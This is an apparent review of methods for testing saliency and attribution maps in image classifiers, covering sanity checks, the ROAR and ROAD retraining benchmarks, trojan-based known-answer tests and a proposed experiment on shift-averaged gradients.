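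They then added up the absolute importance inside the patch for each of several methods. SmoothGrad and most of the others assigned the patch a substantial amount. The exceptions were DeepLift and their own method, RectGrad, which passes the gradient through a unit only if the unit's activity times its gradient exceeds a threshold.

This is good evidence that a gradient map does not show which features are useful for the task, but weaker evidence that the map misdescribes the network. Suppose the score is three times an object's brightness plus twice the value of a patch pixel, and that pixel is always 0.5 during training. The score then equals three times the brightness plus 1 on every training image, so training does not penalize the dependence on the patch. The derivative for the patch pixel is 2, which is accurate because changing the pixel would change the score.

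Kim and colleagues attribute the noise to irrelevant features that pass through the ReLUs. In a second experiment, they outlined the objects in 100 images and gradually switched off activity in the network's feature maps. Switching off the object's activity reduced the correct class's lead much more than switching off the background's, yet the feature maps seemed to retain both kinds of activity about equally. This cause of noise is separate from the sampling grid, and averaging over shifts would remove the resulting noise only where it cancels between positions. Kim and colleagues caution that some of the noise in a map may not correspond to irrelevant features.

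A newer test varies whether a feature is informative. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark covering part of the image appeared on 80 percent of the dog photographs and 20 percent of the cat photographs. In a second version, it appeared on half of the dog photographs and half of the cat photographs. The third version had no watermark.

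The networks trained on the uneven version did use the watermark. Clark and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a network ranks a random dog photograph above a random cat photograph. This probability was 0.92 when the test images had the same imbalance, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

The maps did not reveal this difference. For each of five attribution methods, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 percent of the variation in this ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps resembled the output of a simple edge detector, which does not use the network.

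Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may still have been correct. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse when half of the test images had one (0.87 instead of 0.90), so the watermark did affect their scores. As with the patch, a map can correctly show that a feature affects the score without showing whether the network learned to rely on it.

The study tested Deconvolution, integrated gradients, Gradient Shap and two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation, but not SmoothGrad or shift averaging. There is little reason to expect shift averaging to do better, because it keeps whatever moves with the picture, including the edges of a watermark.

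### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed that a saliency map should at least change when the network's learned weights do. They took an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet and replaced its weights with random ones in 17 steps, starting at the output. After each step, they compared the new map with the original. They also trained smaller networks on images of handwritten digits and clothing after shuffling the labels, which forced the networks to memorize the images.

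Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the signs of the values soon bore no relation to those in the original map, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible because both methods multiply by the image. SmoothGrad maps, like plain gradient maps, changed substantially when the labels were randomized.

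A shift-averaged gradient should pass too, because for any weights it is the exact gradient of the score averaged over shifts. But the test is easy to pass. Even a program that used the weights to seed a random pattern of dots would pass, since new weights would give new dots.

Adebayo and colleagues also analysed a network with one convolution of stride 1, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Its gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLUs around that pixel are active. In a uniform area, they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, only some are active, so the gradient varies. The map therefore looks like the output of an edge detector, even when the weights are random.

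This network has no strides, so away from the borders its gradient moves exactly with the image, and averaging over shifts leaves the map unchanged. Even a perfectly stable map can show little more than the edges within the image.

Applying weight randomization to the difference between two maps could help clarify the dispute. If grid patterns account for much of the similarity between the maps of trained and untrained networks, shift averaging should make those maps less alike. That result would show that the removed part came from the architecture, though the trained network might still be affected by it. Adebayo and colleagues also point out that information about an architecture can itself be useful.

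### Removing pixels and retraining

Deleting pixels can lower a network's accuracy simply because the altered images are unlike its training images, which is a basic weakness of deletion tests. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) demonstrated this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* with a ResNet50 that classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. But a new network trained on such images reached 63.53 percent, so most of the information was still there, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images like these.

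Their benchmark, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore trains a new network after each deletion:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images, and repeat this five times.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall counts in favour of the map.

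Hooker and colleagues tested 18 kinds of map on ImageNet and on photographs of birds and food. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did worse than a random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad, with 15 noisy copies, was also no better than random, and was often worse than a single gradient. Two variants did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging, and VarGrad takes the variance of the derivatives instead of their average.

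Squaring, like taking absolute values, keeps positive and negative derivatives from cancelling, which can change the ranking. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 3 and −3 in two noisy copies, and another has a derivative of 1 in both. The signed averages are 0 and 1, but the averages of the squares are 9 and 1, so the ranking reverses. Derivatives can also cancel in the signed average over shifts. Squaring without noisy copies brought the single-gradient methods only slightly above random, so it does not explain the whole improvement.

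Kim and colleagues later ran the same benchmark on CIFAR-10 and averaged the accuracy over all levels of deletion, where lower is better. The averages were 0.557 for the plain gradient, 0.556 for a random ranking, 0.554 for SmoothGrad and 0.539 for RectGrad. These differences are small, and each point comes from only three trained networks.

### What retraining leaves open

In the reviews NeurIPS published of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), one reviewer pointed out that a saliency map is supposed to explain the original network, while ROAR measures newly trained ones. Suppose a network recognizes digits only by a telltale mark in the corner. A faithful map would highlight the mark. Once the mark is removed, a new network could learn from the digit itself and do well, so the faithful map would get a poor score.

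Hooker and colleagues reply that a fall in accuracy after retraining still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original network. They also measure accuracy at several levels of deletion, because removing redundant features lowers accuracy only once all of them are gone. In an artificial task where 4 of 16 features were useful, they deleted the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 were gone. Sarpong and Commey consider ROAR one of the more defensible tests for this reason, although the computation it requires has limited it to small experiments.

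The poor results for standard methods may reflect the benchmark more than the maps. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random scores on three datasets and traced them to negative values in the maps. For example, pointed ears may be evidence for "husky" but stronger evidence for "wolf", so a map for "husky" can give them a negative value. Deleting the pixels with the highest values first then leaves the ears in the husky pictures but removes them from the wolf pictures. Pointed ears become an excellent sign of a husky in the altered data, and the new network learns to use them.

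Cai and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels instead of deleting them. Integrated gradients then did best in all their small-scale tests, ahead of SmoothGrad and the plain gradient. To save computation, they also developed a version of the test that retrains only the network's last layer on a tenth of the data, and applied it to ImageNet.

There, integrated gradients averaged over noisy copies was the best method for a ResNet50. On the transformer Swin-T, integrated gradients alone was hardly better than random, and adding noise restored its performance. This is some of the better evidence that averaging over altered copies can help a map highlight usable features, although it concerns noise rather than shifts, and integrated gradients rather than the plain gradient.

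The test itself is less well supported. Cai and colleagues expected on theoretical grounds that integrated gradients would beat SmoothGrad, and they treat the test's agreement with this expectation as evidence for the test. The test therefore cannot independently confirm the same ranking. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top pixels, and found that this barely distinguished the methods.

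### Why smooth maps can score better

A smooth map may do well in a deletion test because of the shape of the area it removes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, showed this with two ways of deleting pixels that ignore the network entirely. One removes scattered random pixels, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs:

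| Share of the picture removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 72.7% | 43.8% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 70% | 67.7% | 17.1% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A network can infer a single missing pixel from its neighbours, but removing a rectangle removes the neighbours too. ROAR would therefore rate a randomly placed rectangle as a far better explanation than randomly scattered pixels, though neither contains any information about the network.

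Song and colleagues then blurred finished maps from several methods and ran ROAR again. Blurring improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved it in 74.

Such processing cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Song and colleagues also prove that a score can improve while a map loses all its information about the network. In their example, an image has two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, and the label is the value of the first. The original map correctly shows which pixel a network relies on. A replacement map that always ranks the first pixel on top is the same for every network, but it gets a better score because deleting its top pixel always destroys the label.

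The theorem does not apply in the same way to shift averaging, which runs the network on new images and so can add information that a single gradient lacks. A ROAR score cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of a smoother map. A fair comparison would blur the plain gradient until it is as smooth as the shift-averaged one, and then test whether the shift-averaged map still does better. Smoothness might also explain the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which Hooker and colleagues noticed tended to remove whole objects.

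The bias may be weaker without retraining. Muzellec and colleagues found that scattered values scored slightly better than a randomly placed smooth spot on their combined insertion and deletion metric.

Retraining has another known problem that works in the opposite direction. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as clues. If deleting the pixels a map highlights leaves a bird-shaped hole, the new network can recognize the bird from the hole's shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how this keeps the test from measuring how much information the deletion removed. A map that locates the object precisely can therefore lose points.

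*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes ROAD as a remedy. ROAD adds noise to the pixel values it fills in, which makes it hard for a network to tell which pixels are original. On CIFAR-10, the results with and without retraining then agreed well enough to make retraining unnecessary. But Song and colleagues found that blurred maps also scored better under ROAD, in 78 of 81 comparisons. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) adds that the rankings from both ROAR and ROAD vary with the network and the dataset.

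*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses ROAR as part of its case for a new method. Deleting the half of the pixels that the method ranked highest reduced a retrained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to about 30 percent, a larger drop than for any competing method. Without a comparison at equal smoothness, it is hard to know how much of that difference comes from finding the right pixels.

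### Familiar deletions, objects and tuned filters

*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) avoids retraining for every map by training a single network on images with random patches missing and using it to test all methods. The test deletes one patch at a time and checks whether the drop in the class score matches the importance the map assigns to that patch. Training on random deletions keeps the test images familiar to the network and prevents it from learning to infer the class from the holes.

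Comparing patch totals would not settle the dispute about grid patterns, though. A patch many pixels wide contains many repeats of a two-pixel alternation, and the highs and lows cancel in the total, so smoothing the map barely changes it.

Deletion scores are also less trustworthy for convolutional networks, where most of the grid effects arise, than for vision transformers. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) compared networks before and after retraining them with half of their patches missing. Retraining changed how a ResNet50 responded to blacked-out patches, but made little difference to a vision transformer, which can leave patches out of its input.

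Localization tests avoid deletion but assume that the network uses the labelled object. If a network recognizes boats by the water around them, a faithful map will mostly highlight areas outside the box around the boat. For this reason, *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) accepts localization only as a proxy and also reports deletion and insertion scores. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) makes the background useless for classification by placing circles, squares and triangles on busy scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, with no connection between scene and shape. Any importance that a map assigns to the scene therefore counts as an error.

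Muzellec and colleagues tuned their filter using the same score they later used to evaluate it, which weakens that score as evidence. If maps with large connected regions score better, tuning will select the filter strength that best produces such regions. Cai and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which other researchers optimised the deletion score directly and obtained deletion orders that change the prediction as much as possible without describing how the model works.

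We could also judge the smoothing filter with a second measure that has different weaknesses. The most useful measure would compare the smoothed maps with what the prediction depends on, in a case where we already know this.

### Networks with a known answer

Researchers can test whether a map shows what a prediction depends on by training a network to depend on a known pattern. In 2023, Casper and colleagues trained networks with "trojans", small patterns that make the network predict a chosen class whenever they appear in an image. They then checked whether 16 attribution methods from the Captum software library highlighted the pattern. They measured each method's error as the average difference between its map, scaled to run from −1 to 1, and a correct map with 1 on the pattern and 0 elsewhere.

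Most of the methods usually beat an edge detector, but all except one usually did worse than a map of zeros. The exception was a method from 2013 that covers parts of the image and records the change in the output.

The blank map is hard to beat when the pattern is small. If the pattern covers 4 percent of the image, a blank map has an error of 0.04. A map that marks the pattern perfectly but has a faint haze of 0.05 everywhere else has an error of 0.048, although anyone looking at it would find the pattern at once. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that a map can score worse than the blank one and still be informative. With this measure, any smoothing that reduces the haze would look like a large improvement, even if it made the pattern no easier to find.

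*A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses a planted pattern differently. It restores the pixels that a map ranks highest to their values in the clean original. If the map highlights the pattern, this removes it. The restored pixels come from a real photograph, so the test creates no blank areas that could distort the network's output.

When we plant a pattern in an image, we know what triggers the prediction, but the network may respond to only part of the pattern. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell apart two images, each with one shape in the centre and a smaller one near the edge. It learned to do so perfectly. It was still always right when shown only the edge shapes, but did no better than chance when shown only the central shapes. A map that highlighted the central shape would have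 looked sensible but been wrong. Likewise, with the shapes on *Where's Waldo?* scenes, a network might recognize a square by its corners.

One study used a network with weights set by hand. Its images contain patches of several colours on a plain background, and the network detects each colour, counts its pixels and outputs the most common colour. Every pixel of the winning colour contributes equally in its favour, every pixel of another foreground colour contributes against it, and the background has no effect. The correct map is therefore known exactly.

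This made it possible to test the tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by how well they matched the correct map, and compared this ranking with those from common tests. They did so for two versions of the network. One ignores unknown colours, and the other responds to them unpredictably, as trained networks often do. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

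| Response to unknown colours | Insertion | Deletion | Correlation with random deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| None | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

The exact correlations are doubtful. Only eight methods were ranked, so a few swaps in rank would change the correlations a great deal. For the unpredictable network, applying the standard formula to the rankings in the paper's appendix gives −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02, which differ from the reported values. Both sets of values suggest that an insertion score is a poor guide when the network behaves erratically on altered images.

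The tests can work well under better conditions. Adapted versions of the three tests matched the correct ranking almost perfectly (0.94, 0.98 and 1.00) in another network with hand-set weights, which counts white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder after dividing the count by 30.

Zhang and colleagues did not test plain gradients or SmoothGrad, but the design of the colour detectors suggests that averaging signed gradients over noise would miss the pixels that decide the outcome. Each detector's output peaks at exactly the right colour and falls off equally on both sides. With a little noise, the slope is positive as often as negative, so the average tends to zero. Averaging the squared gradients would keep these pixels in the map. This matches the advantage of SmoothGrad-Squared in Hooker and colleagues' benchmark, although trained networks rarely contain such symmetrical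 peaks.

This network counts every pixel equally regardless of its position, so shift averaging would have nothing to correct. Testing shift averaging requires a network that uses known features and also depends on the grid in a known way.

### An experiment with known dependence on the grid

Such an experiment could start from the layer that reads only every second column. The same weights serve for two sets of pictures. Blocks with an even width get the same score in every position, so the alignment does not affect the decision. For lines one pixel wide, it decides everything. The arithmetic already gives the results for this layer, with each derivative multiplied by its pixel value:

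| Picture | Effect of erasing the object | Plain gradient and SmoothGrad | Shift average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block two pixels wide | 5 | 5 on one pixel, 0 on the other | 2.5 on each |
| Line on a column the layer reads | 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Line on a column the layer skips | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

Blurring each derivative with its neighbour would give the same values as the shift average here, because the layer is linear. To distinguish the two methods, an experiment needs ReLUs and max pooling, whose gradients depend on both the image and the grid. It also needs a decoy patch beside each object, similar in brightness but in a colour the network ignores. Blurring would spread importance onto the decoy, but shift averaging should not, as long as the network ignores the decoy in every position.

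The correct map has to come from the design. One could replace whole objects and decoys with the background colour and record the change in the score. For the blocks, the design also implies that equal parts should get equal importance. All replacements should use colours that the network handles normally, so that no altered image is unfamiliar. Averaging the effect of slightly changing each pixel in every position would not give a fair reference, because the shift average is defined this way and would match it automatically.

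The experiment would then compare these maps:

- the plain gradient
- SmoothGrad
- a blurred gradient, with the blur adjusted to make it as smooth as the shift average
- the shift average, covering every alignment with the grid exactly once
- a random map with the same blur, to reveal any preference for smoothness

SmoothGrad and the shift average should use the same number of copies, which would be 64 for a network with a total stride of 8. The comparison should include both signed and squared versions, because squaring mattered a lot in ROAR.

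Trained networks may behave differently from those with hand-set weights, so a second stage would train networks on similar pictures. For some networks, the label would depend on an object's colour, and for others on whether a line falls on an even or an odd column. Before computing any maps, the experimenter would swap these features to check that each network uses the intended one, and discard any that don't.

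If the artefact view is right, the shift average will beat the equally smooth blur in the networks that use colour, and will keep importance off the decoys. If it only does as well as the blur, the extra runs of the network have no benefit. If the opposing view is right, the plain gradient will match the effect of small changes better in every network, and the shift average will fail in the networks that use the column. Both predictions could come true, in which case ordinary classifiers would need their own check, such as replacing a natural feature at every alignment and recording how much its effect on the score varies.
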